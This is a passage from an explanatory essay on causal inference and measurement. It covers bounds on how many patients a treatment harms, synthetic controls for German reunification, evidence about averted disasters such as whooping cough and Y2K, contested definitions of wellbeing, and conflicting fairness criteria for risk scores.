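The term in brackets is 8 points here. If the city assigns places by lottery, the two groups would have had roughly the same average without lessons, and the term gets closer to zero as the groups get larger. The lottery also evens out differences that nobody has thought of, such as how often a grandparent reads to the child.

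This works only if officials follow the lottery, researchers can trace both groups, and what one child receives doesn't affect the others. Even then, the result is an average. Holland warned that if effects vary a lot between people, the average may be irrelevant to a particular person, however carefully researchers estimate it. Researchers can partly check whether effects vary by comparing average effects across groups of children, but equal averages don't prove that every child gained the same amount.

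### How many people a successful treatment may have harmed

Suppose 60% of patients recover with a treatment and 50% without it, in an experiment so large that we can ignore chance. The treatment could have helped 10% of patients and harmed nobody, but the same results would appear if it had helped 50% and harmed 40%.

Each patient belongs to one of four groups: those who would recover either way, those who would recover only with the treatment, those who would recover only without it, and those who would not recover either way. The treatment helps the second group and harms the third. The experiment provides two equations:

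recover either way + helped = 60%

recover either way + harmed = 50%

Subtracting the second from the first shows that the share helped is 10 percentage points larger than the share harmed. To find either share, researchers would need to know what share of patients would recover with or without treatment. That share is at most 50%, because only half recover without treatment, and at least 10%, because the 60% who recover with treatment and the 50% who recover without it add up to 110%. The two extremes are as follows.

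| Patients who would | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 50% | 10% |
| Recover only with treatment (helped) | 10% | 50% |
| Recover only without treatment (harmed) | 0% | 40% |
| Not recover either way | 40% | 0% |

*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits these bounds to a 2004 paper by Gadbury and colleagues. Neither a larger experiment nor complete records of what happened to every patient would narrow them.

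The range matters most when people care about what happens to each individual. Suppose a new asylum procedure raises the share of genuine refugees who receive protection from 50% to 60%. In the most harmful case in the table, the new procedure refuses 40% of genuine refugees, all of whom the old one would have protected. Someone who cares only about the total number protected may accept this. But if each refugee has a right to a correct decision, protecting one does not make up for wrongly refusing another.

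The same uncertainty affects claims to have improved someone's life. Of the patients who took the treatment and recovered, between one sixth (10 out of 60) and five sixths (50 out of 60) owe their recovery to it. A doctor who meets one of them can't say whether the treatment probably caused the recovery without knowing more about the patient or the disease.

Such knowledge can help a good deal. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) showed how to calculate the narrowest possible bounds from what researchers know about each person. Suppose half the patients are young and half are old, and the experiment gives these results.

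| Patients | Recover with treatment | Recover without | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 90% | 40% | 0% to 10% |
| Old | 30% | 60% | 30% to 60% |
| All | 60% | 50% | 15% to 35% |

The overall recovery rates are the same as before, but now it is certain that the treatment harms at least 15% of patients. Doctors can act on this by treating only the young.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

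Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved a more general result about which questions people can answer with data. The result builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of question. The first concerns what people can learn by watching, such as whether people who take aspirin tend to lose their headaches. The second concerns interventions, such as whether taking an aspirin will make a person's headache go away. The third concerns what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

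An invented example of a drug shows why simply observing patients can mislead. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to nobody. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest, and doctors have mostly been giving it to the resistant patients. An experiment would show that giving it to everyone lowers survival.

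Even an experiment may leave the third kind of question open. Suppose half of all patients survive with a second drug and half survive without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. Every experiment that gives or withholds the drug would have the same result in both cases. But a patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway if it does nothing, and would have lived without it if it saves half and kills half.

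Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem shows that such ambiguity is normal. In general, observations alone do not determine the effects of interventions, and experiments alone do not determine what would have happened to a particular individual. People have to add assumptions about how the causes work, and neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power would remove this need.

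"In general" here means that if someone picked a causal model at random from all the possible ones, the chance of picking an exception would be zero, just as a dart has no chance of hitting one exact point. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) adds that the step from observations to interventions has no exceptions, though the step from interventions to individuals has some. For example, if everyone recovers with a treatment and nobody recovers without it, the treatment caused each patient's recovery. Real causal systems aren't picked at random, so such cases (a light switch is one) may be more common in practice than the theorem suggests.

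Researchers can also answer some questions of the third kind with better experiments. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, study quantities that researchers can estimate through a method called counterfactual randomization. For example, researchers could ask patients which treatment they would choose and then assign treatments by lottery anyway. This would show how patients who would have refused a drug fare on average when they take it, but it wouldn't show both outcomes for any one patient.

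### A West Germany that never reunified

A country has no control group, and no other country is quite like it. The synthetic control method therefore builds a comparison from several countries. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) explains the method with a study of the economic cost of German reunification in 1990 to the former West Germany.

The researchers chose 16 other industrialized countries that had not gone through anything similar. They collected figures from before 1990 that help predict growth, such as income per person, inflation, schooling and investment. A computer then searched for the weighted average of the 16 countries that came closest to West Germany on these figures, using weights that could not be negative and had to add up to one. The best match was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. The other eleven countries received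 no weight.

The last step was to calculate the same weighted average for each year after 1990, as an estimate of what West Germany's income would have been without reunification:

estimated effect in year t = West Germany's income in year t − Σ (country's weight × country's income in year t)

Before 1990, West Germany's actual and predicted incomes per person are almost the same. Afterwards, actual income falls below the prediction. *Synthetic Control with Prediction Intervals* re-estimates the gap as close to zero in 1991 and $3,465 per person in 2003, about 11% of the predicted income.

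Nobody can observe West Germany without reunification, so the researchers tested their estimate indirectly. They reran the analysis as if reunification had happened in 1980. The synthetic country still followed West Germany through the 1980s, and the gap again appeared around 1990. They also removed each of the five countries in turn, and the estimated effect was always negative.

Finally, they pretended that each of the other 16 countries had reunified in 1990 and measured how much worse its synthetic version fitted after that date than before. Of the 17 countries, the fit worsened most for West Germany. If each country had been equally likely to rank first by chance, the probability of this result would be 1 in 17, or about 6%. But West Germany was not chosen at random, and it is hard to say what reunification would have meant in other countries. Abadie asks, for example, which country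 France would have reunified with.

### Where synthetic control can go wrong

A close match before the event can be an accident, especially if the record is short or there are many countries to choose from. A weighted average also can't match a country that is more extreme than all the others. West Germany's inflation was 2.6%, so low that even its synthetic version had a higher rate, 3.5%. Reunification may also have affected the comparison countries, for example by drawing German investment away from Austria. Austria would then have been richer without reunification, and the true cost to West Germany would be larger than the estimate.

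Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, objects that the researchers left out countries that did badly in the 1990s, which may exaggerate the cost of reunification. Abadie generally advises dropping a country that suffered a large shock if that shock would not have hit the country under study. This is sensible, but it requires a judgment about the history that the method is supposed to estimate. A researcher who drops a country because it had a banking crisis must already believe that West Germany would not have had one.

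Francis also found that the study had reported incomes in each year's current prices but labelled them as constant 2002 dollars. In *Erratum*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025) accepted the correction but replied that the percentage effects stand. When they adjusted incomes for inflation before choosing the weights, the weights hardly changed.

Francis's last objection is more serious. Comparisons of real income between countries depend on which year's prices one uses, so Francis repeated the study with each year from 1960 to 2003. Only 8 of the 44 versions gave a probability below 10%. With 17 countries, a probability that low requires West Germany to rank first, since second place gives 2 in 17, or 12%. Reunification may still have lowered West German income, but in the other 36 versions West Germany stood out less clearly from countries where nothing comparable had happened.

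Income is also one of the easier outcomes to study this way. It has a long annual record, and incomes in rich countries tend to rise and fall together, so a mixture of other rich countries can approximate West Germany. There is no such agreed record of a country's respect for rights. The comparison also becomes less credible over time as countries go through other upheavals, which is a problem for studying a constitution, because it may matter most a century after its adoption.

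### What AI can add

AI can narrow the range of estimates for the share of people a treatment harms. With enough information about each patient, a model may find groups in which nearly everyone recovers with the treatment. If 98% of a group recover, the treatment can't have harmed more than 2% of them. But if recovery depends partly on luck, some uncertainty about the share will remain however good the model is.

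AI can also try thousands of combinations of countries, predictors and price years for a synthetic control. If researchers publish all the results, readers can see how much the answer depends on these choices. But a government looking for a flattering result can use the same search to find one. As a safeguard, Abadie suggests that researchers publish the weights before anyone knows the outcome, which is possible because the weights depend only on data from before the event.

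A more ambitious idea is to simulate a whole society, with a language model playing each citizen, and run it with and without a new law. The fundamental problem largely disappears inside the simulation, because the researcher can start the same citizens from the same point twice. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) reaches a similar result for a single language model. The answers it might have given to a different prompt have the same probabilities as the answers it gives when someone enters that prompt, so questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals all have the same numerical answer. But this result is about language models, and real citizens may behave differently.

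Reproducing a country's actual history is a weak test of a simulation. Two simulations can match every year of the record, just as the two accounts of the second drug matched every experiment, and still disagree about what another law would have done. A language model's training data may also describe the history it is supposed to reproduce. If the data cover Germany in the 1990s, for example, the model may be partly recalling that decade rather than predicting it.

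A better test is to have the simulation predict the results of experiments that its training data could not have included, and publish the predictions first. GPT-4's success in the *Nature* study of social science experiments is encouraging, because experiments involve interventions. But predicting how people respond to a changed questionnaire is much easier than predicting how parties, courts and newspapers would respond to each other over decades under a different constitution.

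Researchers could get closer to that problem with a version of the 1980 check. They could train a model only on text from before some date, have it predict the effects of later reforms that reached some regions by lottery, and compare its predictions with the measured effects. If it predicted dozens of these effects well, its estimate for a reform that covered a whole country would deserve some trust. Agreement between several models would be weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

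### Whether theory can fill the gap

Engineers often make counterfactual claims. After a bridge collapses, they may conclude that it would have stood with thicker girders, and a court will believe them even though nobody built that bridge. Bareinboim and colleagues accept such reasoning where scientists know the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics, and can calculate what would have happened. The theorem applies to people who have data but don't know the mechanisms.

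Holland's first solution works for engineers because one girder behaves much like another of the same steel, so they can rely on tests of other structures. Publishing a theory about girders also doesn't change how they behave. Even in physics, though, good theory is not always enough. Meteorologists know the laws that govern the air very well, but they can't say whether it would have rained on a particular day if the weather had been slightly different two months earlier, because small differences grow.

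Calculation can largely answer some social questions. With the ballots from a British election, an analyst can work out exactly how many seats each party would have won under proportional representation if everyone had voted the same way. But under that system, some people who voted for a large party to avoid wasting their vote would have chosen a small one, and new parties might have stood. The analyst can estimate these changes from countries that have switched systems, though there are few of them and each switched in different circumstances. The seat estimate might be off by a few dozen, but an estimate of the laws Parliament would have passed over the next twenty years would be mostly guesswork.

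## Harms that were averted

If engineers strengthen a river wall and the town behind it stays dry, residents may conclude that the river was never dangerous. This is the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. In Rose's prevention paradox, by contrast, prevention averts some cases of a disease that still strikes many people, but each participant benefits too little to notice.

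Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) argues that the more people believe a warning, the less credit they give it afterwards. In the 1980s, scientists warned that damage to the ozone layer would cause skin cancers. Governments responded with the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals responsible. A critic later cited the warnings as an example of exaggeration.

A town with a flood wall may stay dry because the wall held back the river, or because the river never rose and the wall was a waste of money. Residents who doubt the wall may be reasonable, because what they see fits both explanations.

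### Whether voters reward prevention

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether the president's party did better in American counties where the federal government had spent more on disaster relief or preparedness in the previous three years. Relief was money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness was money spent beforehand, for example on flood control. The study used county data on election results, federal spending and disaster damage for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

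When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. By the same estimates, the party lost 0.23 points when preparedness spending rose by the same amount, but the margin of error was 0.35, so preparedness spending may have had no effect. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so the damage avoided per extra dollar was:

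(0.00105 × $47 billion) ÷ (0.01 × $670 million) = $7.37

Flood defences last longer than one cycle. Adding the later benefits, discounted by 4% a year for interest and 6% a year for wear, brought the total to about $15.

This $15 is an estimate of harm that never happened. The statistical error in the 0.105% alone gives a range of roughly $3 to $27, and if defences wore out at 12% a year, the central figure would be about $9. Healy and Malhotra also point out that $15 is an average, so the next dollar would achieve less if the government had already chosen the most urgent projects.

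Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. Relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect, although a cleared road is easy to see. The votes may therefore reflect a preference for cheques over public goods, rather than the invisibility of averted floods. If so, the result is weaker evidence for the preparedness paradox than it first appears.

### Why sensible voters might distrust prevention

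Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a model in which rational voters re-elect leaders who spend too little on disaster prevention and would punish those who spent more. Voters can see the spending, but they don't know how likely a disaster is or whether a politician is corrupt. Corrupt politicians can profit from prevention projects, so they want to build them whether or not the projects are needed.

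Suppose that 20 of 100 mayors are corrupt and that a quarter of the towns have a dangerous river. All 20 corrupt mayors build a flood wall, but of the 80 honest mayors, only the 20 with a dangerous river do. Half the mayors who build are therefore corrupt and none of the others are, so a voter who wants an honest mayor has good reason to vote against anyone who builds. If honest mayors foresee this and stop building, a wall becomes an even surer sign of corruption. Voters then know that they are getting too little protection, but it is still rational for them to re-elect mayors who don't build.

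UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* (2022) describes a laboratory game that comes close to testing this idea. Students played citizens, who could pay to prevent a simulated disaster, and leaders, who knew the true cost and could exaggerate it. Citizens contributed less when leaders stood to gain from exaggerating. Talbot Andrews, one of the researchers, cited a small-town mayor in Oklahoma who embezzled $4 million of prevention money not earmarked for any particular project.

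Voters may also doubt that prevention works, even when they think the politician is honest. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people in southern Malawi, where rivers flood almost every year, to choose between invented candidates for parliament. They favoured those who had worked on relief over those who had worked on preparedness. But when told that the preparedness had been effective, they valued it about as much as effective relief. Hartmann found no evidence that fear of corruption explained their doubts about preparedness. Outside the experiment, nobody tells voters how bad a flood would have been without the preparations.

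### What voters say they want

Telling people how much preparedness can save raises their support for it only a little, even when the claimed savings are large. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. Those who received no extra information gave preparedness about $44 million. Those who first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave it about $5 million more. People who had lived through a disaster were no more supportive of preparedness than anyone else.

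In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short dispute the idea that voters undervalue prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

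Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Of the referendums that state legislatures put on the ballot at general elections, voters approved 75% overall and 82% of the 11 on disaster prevention. The difference amounts to less than one referendum among the 11, but the result suggests that voters are no more hostile to prevention than to other proposals.

These findings are compatible with the county data because survey respondents knew which governor had paid for prevention, whereas real voters may never hear about it. Politicians may also be unaware that voters support prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that voters want more spending on both preparedness and relief, while legislators remain more willing to pay for relief.

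But people may want prevention in advance without giving it credit later. The imaginary governors had spent money, and nobody had to judge whether their spending had caused a quiet decade. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) quotes Short's advice that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation. The first condition is the hardest to show.

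### Whooping cough in Japan

The harms averted by vaccination are among the easier ones to measure, because people sometimes stop vaccinating. In 1974, nearly 80% of Japanese children received the whooping cough vaccine, and the country had 393 reported cases and no deaths, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Then rumours spread that the vaccine was unsafe and no longer needed. By 1976, only about 10% of infants were getting it. In 1979, Japan had more than 13,000 cases and 41 deaths. It introduced a new vaccine in 1981, and cases fell again.

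Whooping cough rose thirtyfold after vaccination collapsed and fell after it resumed. The disease's normal cycle of a few years does not easily explain this, and neither does the fact that doctors may report more cases once they are worried about an outbreak. Britain also had large epidemics after its own vaccination rate collapsed in the 1970s.

The lapse shows what vaccination was preventing in Japan in the late 1970s. It is weaker evidence of how many lives the vaccine had saved since the 1950s, because nutrition and medical care had also improved.

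### The Year 2000 computer fault

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of widespread failures on 1 January 2000, and companies and governments spent as much as $500 billion worldwide on checking and repairs. Very little went wrong, and the economist John Quiggin argued that most of the money spent specifically on the date problem had been wasted.

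Quiggin's main evidence in *The Y2K scare* (2005) was that countries that prepared little also had few problems. Italy's official committee on the Y2K bug first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems. British advisers warned travellers to stay away. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did small businesses and schools elsewhere that had done little to prepare.

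Officials replied that less prepared countries depended less on computers and could borrow solutions that others had worked out. They also said that firms had quietly fixed many faults. In surveys before the date change, more than 70% of companies said they had already experienced glitches, almost none of which the public had noticed. Quiggin replied that if firms could fix faults so easily when they appeared, most firms could have waited. He also found it absurd to describe Italy as a country without many computers, and asked why Australia had not borrowed solutions too.

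Quiggin's argument is convincing for ordinary office systems, but the comparison with Italy can't show that repairs to critical systems were unnecessary, because Italy made some of those repairs itself. It also doesn't show what would have happened if every country had waited, leaving no solutions to borrow. The Japanese lapse is better evidence because, within the same country, harm rose when protection fell and declined when protection returned.

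The case also shows that the preparedness paradox can work in reverse. When nothing happens, people can give prevention too much credit as well as too little. Anyone who recommended a full program of repairs could attribute a quiet New Year to its success, while those who recommended waiting for faults to appear risked the blame if a system failed.

### Counting lives that were never lost

Where prevention has not lapsed, researchers often have to model the harm it averted. In *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020–2024* (2025), Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that the vaccines prevented about 2.5 million deaths worldwide (range 1.4 to 4.0 million). In 2022, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues had estimated 14.4 million deaths prevented in the first year of vaccination alone, or 19.8 million when they fitted the model to excess deaths instead of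 officially reported ones.

The gap is far too large to be random error. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

deaths averted = vaccinated people who were infected × risk of death without the vaccine × share of those deaths that the vaccine prevents

Researchers have to infer the risk of death without the vaccine either from unvaccinated people, who may differ in age or health, or from earlier waves of infection, when the virus and the treatments were different. The calculation multiplies its three inputs, so if each could be a third higher or a third lower, the highest estimate would be eight times the lowest.

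Ioannidis and colleagues used a method close to this multiplication. Watson and colleagues simulated how the epidemic would have spread without vaccines, so their estimate also includes people who escaped infection because others were vaccinated. Estimating that benefit requires further assumptions about a world without vaccines. For example, if fear would have kept people at home for longer, the vaccines prevented fewer deaths, though they also spared people the isolation.

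Both estimates imply that the vaccines saved millions of lives, so the disagreement hardly affects whether vaccination was worthwhile, but it greatly affects how vaccines compare with other ways of spending the same money.

### How averted harms become visible

Four kinds of evidence can reveal an averted harm without relying entirely on a model.

| Evidence | What it allows people to compare | Main weakness |
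|---|---|---|
| Near misses | How far a danger got before a safeguard stopped it | Somebody still has to estimate what would have followed |
| Lapses | Harm before, during and after a gap in protection | Something else may have changed at the same time |
| Staggered adoption | Places that have a safeguard and places still waiting for it | Early adopters may face different risks |
| Insurance losses | Protected and unprotected property in the same disaster | Insured owners may be unusually careful |

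The flooding that a river wall prevents can be easy to measure. If the water rises two metres above street level on the river side, an engineer can work out which houses would have flooded, and residents can see the mark. Insurance records are useful for comparing damage because one storm hits thousands of buildings, some with reinforced roofs and some without. But the records can be incomplete. Healy and Malhotra cite research that only 20% to 27% of households in high-risk flood areas of the United States had flood insurance in the mid-1990s.

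Lapses, staggered adoption and insurance losses provide evidence of averted harm only if the harm happens to somebody. They work for floods and whooping cough because these recur. For a disaster that would strike the whole world at once and has never happened, the only evidence is near misses.

### Whether AI adds evidence or only estimates

AI could find many more near misses and lapses. Hospitals and railways hold many incident reports, and a language model could read all of them and find cases where one safeguard failed and another held. It could also match insurance claims to aerial photographs taken before a storm to identify which houses had stronger roofs. These comparisons would use real cases, but an organization that hides its near misses would still look safe.

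With AI, modelled estimates also take much less work to produce, so it is again easier to search for a flattering one. When prevention lapses, researchers can test the models on forecasts published in advance. For example, when a region cuts a vaccination program, they can compare each model's forecast of the resulting cases with the later count.

Averted harms are easier to measure in software, because engineers can copy a system and run it without the safeguard. AI agents could run unrepaired versions of archived 1990s programs with the clock set to 1 January 2000 and record what broke. This could show how many faults the repairs prevented in those programs. Quiggin's case for waiting, however, depends on how quickly payroll staff would have noticed a wrong date and corrected it by hand, which this test would not measure.

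## Contestedness: goods people define differently

Everyone agrees that a payroll program has failed if it stops paying people, so engineers can count such failures. But people don't agree on what makes a life go well. Two researchers could have complete records of a woman's moods, health, income and choices and still disagree about which were her best years, because one thinks pleasure matters most and the other thinks freedom does.

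### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the standard account of such disputes in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He imagined a bowling championship without points or judges, in which the title belongs to whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed, another on direction and a third on spin. Every bowler needs a little of each, so all the supporters are talking about the same game, but they disagree about what matters most. Each group calls its own team the champions and tries to win over the others.

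A concept is essentially contested, in Gallie's sense, if it meets seven conditions:

1. The word praises an achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people judge it as a whole.
3. People can rank the parts in different orders of importance without contradicting themselves.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs.
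6. All sides trace their use back to a shared model whose authority they accept.
7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps to keep the achievement alive or improve it.

Gallie's examples included art, democracy and social justice. Some people think social justice means rewarding merit, while others think it means cooperating so that everyone who contributes can live decently. Many people find both ideas appealing, and parents teach both when they encourage a child to excel and to help the family.

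People who argue about social justice usually carry on after both sides have explained what they mean. Most disagreements over words are easier to end. A chemist can determine whether a painter used oils. "Tall" is vague, but people can agree to draw the line at 180 cm and lose nothing they care about. Two people who argue about whether a town is rich may be confused because one is thinking of incomes and the other of savings, and they will probably stop once they notice. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, finds that arguments about "competence" and "professionalism" in medical training, like those about social justice, persist despite sharper definitions and better data.

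Gallie thought such disputes could be rational. In his example of rival sports teams, a brilliant display of fast bowling may convert a wavering supporter of another team, and that team's firmer supporters may admit that their side now has to improve. An argument can therefore have force even for people it does not convert. But Gallie saw no general principle that could establish which team really plays best.

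Wellbeing meets most of these conditions, but it is hard to name a model that everyone who uses the word looks back to. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, defends the requirement for such a model, which other interpreters play down or dismiss. Whether a good meets this requirement makes little difference to measurement, which becomes difficult as soon as people give the parts of the good different weights.

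### Why measuring such a good means taking a side

Wellbeing is also a thick concept, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for an idea that both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls a boss cruel describes how the boss treats people and condemns it. "Good" and "right" are thin concepts because they evaluate without describing much. As the philosopher Anna Alexandrova explains in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, wellbeing is good to have, and it also involves some health and not being depressed or lonely. People may agree about a thick concept, so thickness alone doesn't make it contested. But a researcher who defines one has to decide which facts count as good or bad.

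The argument that nobody can measure a contested good neutrally has four premises:

1. To measure a good, someone has to choose a definition of it.
2. Thoughtful people favour different definitions because they value the parts of the good differently.
3. These definitions rank some people, places or policies in different orders.
4. The facts about those cases do not show which definition is right.

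Anyone who uses a single measure to rank cases on which the definitions disagree therefore takes a side in a dispute about values. This doesn't show that contested goods can't be measured at all, because it applies only to those cases.

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. Alexandrova argues that people often learn what to value by learning facts. Developmental psychologists came to see a child's attachment to a carer as crucial to wellbeing partly because they knew how growing up in institutions had harmed orphans. Facts can therefore rule out some definitions and make others more attractive, but this doesn't show that they always leave only one.

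### Three accounts of one life

On the pleasure account, wellbeing is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, which psychologists can measure by asking people how they feel at various moments of the day. On the life-satisfaction account, it is a person's own judgment of how their life is going overall. On the capability account, developed by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, wellbeing depends on what people are really able to do and be, such as staying healthy, getting an education or taking part in politics, whether or not they use those opportunities.

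Consider an invented woman called Nora at four stages of her life.

| Stage of Nora's life | Waking time in a good mood | Her satisfaction with life, out of 10 | Basic opportunities she has, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenties: works in a beach café and feels she is drifting | 80% | 5 | 5 |
| Thirties: seriously ill and in debt | 20% | 2 | 3 |
| Forties: poor, and struggling with the novel she always wanted to write | 45% | 9 | 6 |
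| Sixties: healthy, well off and rather bored | 60% | 6 | 10 |

Nora's best decade was her twenties on the pleasure account, her forties on the life-satisfaction account and her sixties on the capability account. Asking about her mood more often would make the pleasure column more accurate, but would not show how much mood matters. Defenders of each account can also answer the others. A defender of capabilities can point out that people are sometimes satisfied with little because they have stopped hoping for more, and a defender of life satisfaction can ask what use Nora's ten opportunities are if she doesn't want them.

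Some apparent conflicts between the accounts turn out to be disagreements about facts. Alexandrova cites a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, in which a high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional wellbeing. Whether economic growth promotes wellbeing then seemed to depend on how wellbeing was defined. In 2023, Kahneman and two colleagues published a reanalysis in which most people's happiness kept rising with income, so better data removed much of the conflict.

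### Stating the value judgment openly

Alexandrova accepts that measuring wellbeing means choosing among contested definitions, but denies that this makes the measures unscientific. She calls "Long commutes are associated with lower wellbeing" a mixed claim, meaning an empirical claim with at least one variable whose definition depends on a value judgment. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had hoped to remove such judgments from science. He would have researchers say only that *if* wellbeing is pleasure, long commutes reduce it, and let others decide whether wellbeing is pleasure.

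Alexandrova replies that researchers would still have to decide which "ifs" to study. Philosophers and religions have also defined wellbeing as knowledge of God or as a meditative state, and nobody can test a claim about commuting under every definition. Researchers also have to make value judgments throughout the details of a study. For example, a researcher who measures children's wellbeing may have to decide when a parent's involvement becomes unhealthy.

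Alexandrova therefore proposes three rules. Researchers should state the value judgments in their measures, check whether their results hold under rival definitions, and, if they don't, let the people affected help choose the definition. The rules address what Alexandrova calls inattention, which is failing to notice that a measure contains a value judgment, and imposition, which is using a definition that the people under study have good reason to reject. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova warns that psychologists often check a new wellbeing questionnaire mainly against similar questionnaires, which makes a philosophical choice look like a technical one.

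The proposal answers the objection that a value judgment makes a measure worthless, but it doesn't answer the argument about neutrality, because a measure the public has chosen openly still favours some conceptions over others.

### Separate scores and unanimous rankings

A government can publish a separate score for each definition of wellbeing, as it can for different kinds of trust. Britain's Office for National Statistics came close to doing this after consulting the public between 2010 and 2012. Its measure of national wellbeing includes happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning, as well as objective indicators such as life expectancy and educational achievement.

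Officials choosing between policies still need to weight the scores, and the weights can change the ranking. If Nora's three scores are each put on a scale from 0 to 1 and count equally, her sixties score highest, at 0.73, and her forties score 0.65. If life satisfaction counts double, her forties move ahead, by 0.71 to 0.70.

Another approach is to rank two situations only when every account agrees. All three accounts rank Nora's thirties last, so a government could help her then without deciding what wellbeing is. The accounts disagree on how to rank any two of her other stages. If their rankings were independent, three accounts would all agree on a pair of situations a quarter of the time, and ten accounts about once in 500. Real accounts agree far more often, because illness, debt and loneliness tend to be bad on all of them. Alexandrova hopes that measures of child wellbeing work like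 this, by tracking conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and closer to other people.

Unanimity among accounts is therefore a good guide to relieving misery but a poor one for choosing between decent lives. Since a single conflicting account prevents unanimity, somebody also has to decide which accounts are reasonable enough to count, which is itself a value judgment.

### Whether people use answer scales alike

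Even if everyone accepted life satisfaction as the definition of wellbeing, the survey answers might mislead. One person's 6 may not mean the same as another's. And as Fabian et al. (2024) explain, the step from 3 to 4 may not represent the same change in satisfaction as the step from 5 to 6.

Suppose everyone in one town rates their satisfaction at 6, while in another town half answer 3 and half answer 8. The first town looks more satisfied, with an average of 6 against 5.5. But if people who answer 8 are twice as satisfied as those who answer 6, each 8 should count as 12, and the second town's average rises to 7.5.

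Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and reversed standard results in all of them by stretching the scale in ways they considered plausible. An earlier version included the Moving to Opportunity housing vouchers. Whether the vouchers made people happier depended on whether happiness follows a bell curve or a distribution with a long upper tail.

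Other economists replied that this objection does not apply to some results. If people in both towns use the scale in the same way, and one town has a larger share of people above every point on it, stretching the scale cannot reverse the ranking. It remained unclear how much people stretch the scale in practice.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to place the points of an 11-point scale along a line, spaced to reflect how they had used it. On an index where 0 means equal gaps and 1 means that one gap takes up the whole line, the average was between 0.15 and 0.20. They then reproduced more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Plausibly unequal gaps could reverse the direction of about 25% of the results, and gaps of any size could reverse about 60%.

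Precise results held up much better. Of those originally significant at the 0.1% level, about 95% stayed significant at the 5% level under any stretching that kept the answers in order. Comparisons of size, such as how much extra income would make up for losing a job, were more fragile. Papers on trust, political preferences and attitudes to risk gave similar results.

Bond and Lang were therefore right that the problem is common, but it does not make happiness surveys useless. Researchers can largely address it by asking people how they use the scale and designing more precise studies. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that differences in how people space the points on the scale were mostly unrelated to their other characteristics, so these differences are less likely to distort comparisons between groups. A habit of modesty that lowers every answer in one country would be a separate problem.

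### When definitions of fairness conflict

For fairness, mathematicians can prove that common definitions conflict. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that both sides could be right, by studying three conditions:

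- **Calibration:** in each group, 80% of the people with a score of 80% are arrested again, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for people who are arrested again:** their average score is the same in both groups.
- **Balance for people who are not arrested again:** their average score is also the same in both groups.

According to the theorem, all three can hold only if the scores predict perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate, which is the share of people who are arrested again. In the following example, each group has 100 people and the scores are calibrated.

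| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 80% | 50, of whom 40 are arrested again | 20, of whom 16 are arrested again |
| People with a score of 20% | 50, of whom 10 are arrested again | 80, of whom 16 are arrested again |
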